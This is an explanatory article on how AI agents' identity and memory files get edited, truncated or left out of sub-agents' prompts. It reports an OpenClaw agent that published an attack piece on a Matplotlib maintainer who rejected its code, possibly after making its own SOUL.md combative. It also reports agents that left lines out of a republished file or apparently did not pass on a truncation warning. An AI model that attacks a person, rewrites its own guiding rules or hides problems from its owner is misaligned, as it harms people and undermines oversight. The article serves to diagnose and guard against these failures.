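Some agents rewrite their own identity files. Bau Lab's agents can edit and extend any of the files that define them, and the lab publishes a dashboard of the edits.

MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, is the best-known case in which self-editing may have mattered. The agent submitted code to the Python plotting library Matplotlib, and after the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published an article attacking him. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February 2026 and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

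In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reprints the agent's SOUL.md. The file included the instruction "Don't stand down" and another to champion free speech, and it ended with an invitation to update the file. The operator did not know when those two instructions had been added or changed.

The agent may have made the file combative through its own edits, or the operator may have written it that way. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the article without direction at 75%, but that figure covers both possibilities, and nobody can tell them apart without a history of edits.

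The agent also published its own copy of the file, which lacked the last several lines. Loading probably didn't truncate the file, because the full file has fewer than 2,000 characters. The agent may have left those lines out when it reproduced the file.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites this case as its reason for denying 13 agents permission to write to their own SOUL.md. The restriction was a precaution. Testing its effect would require running the same agents with and without permission to edit the file, then comparing their files and behaviour over time.

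An agent that edits its own file could also make a temporary cut permanent. For example, the harness might load only the first part of Rosa's file, and the agent might then tidy the file by overwriting it with a new version of that part. The rule about outsiders would then be gone from the disk too, and raising the size limit would not bring it back. Making the file read-only prevents this, and keeping earlier versions at least allows the rule to be restored.

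### Two first-hand reports

Two users' accounts show how a gap can appear in daily use. Both are anecdotes, with no logs or comparison.

ThemePerks' *My AI Was Running on Half Its Memory* describes an OpenClaw assistant whose main memory file had grown to about 25,000 characters. The limit was 12,000, so for weeks each session started with about half the notes. The assistant's answers stayed coherent and confident, and it never mentioned a problem. The owner learned that the file was being cut off from an error message in the system feed, and raised the limit to 30,000.

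The limit matches OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, but two details are doubtful. The owner says the bottom half was missing, whereas OpenClaw's code from early 2026 removed the middle. The owner also says the system gives no warning, although by default the harness could add one to the prompt. The model may have received that warning and not passed it on to the owner. The owner does not mention a wrong answer, so the harm is unknown.

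The other report, Renze's *What Happens When Your AI Agent's Memory Gets Full*, describes an agent that was coordinating several sub-agents on 20 February 2026 when compaction replaced its conversation history with a summary. The agent then greeted its user with "Hey! I'm here", as if they had never worked together.

The article is weaker evidence because it is written in the agent's voice, and an agent that has lost its history can describe the loss only from records or from what someone tells it. The article's remedy is to save the current task, pending proposals and open decisions to a file before any major operation.

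### Sub-agents with partial files

Sub-agents receive an incomplete self-description by design. In OpenClaw, they get AGENTS.md but not SOUL.md, and their prompts omit the sections on memory, messaging and the user's identity. If someone has copied Rosa's permission to share the calendar into AGENTS.md without its exception, a sub-agent that answers scheduling requests gets only the permission.

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, most sub-agents in Claude Code load CLAUDE.md but not the main agent's conversation. Two built-in sub-agents, Explore and Plan, load neither. Most rules in CLAUDE.md don't need to reach them, because they cannot use the tools for writing or editing files and the main agent reads their results with CLAUDE.md in its context. If a rule must reach them, Anthropic advises users to restate it when they ask for the work.

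A rule that exists only in the chat reaches an ordinary sub-agent only if the main agent includes it in the task message. Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, up to five levels deep. If each agent passed on the rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would reach the fifth level 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

A fork avoids this problem by inheriting the whole conversation, but it also inherits outdated conclusions. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) found that inheriting the full context harmed some smaller models. They could act on a conclusion that the main agent had since abandoned, even when they also had the correct evidence.

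To save tokens, the vendor ClawSouls offers a modified OpenClaw that supplies the identity files on every turn but USER.md and TOOLS.md only on the first. ClawSouls assumes that those two files stay in the conversation history, but they don't if they enter through the system prompt, as they do in OpenClaw. The agent then has neither file after the first turn. Paul lost its persona in the same way. An operator can find out what a later turn or a sub-agent receives by inspecting the prompt that the harness sends. The files on disk and the agent's tone won't show what is missing.
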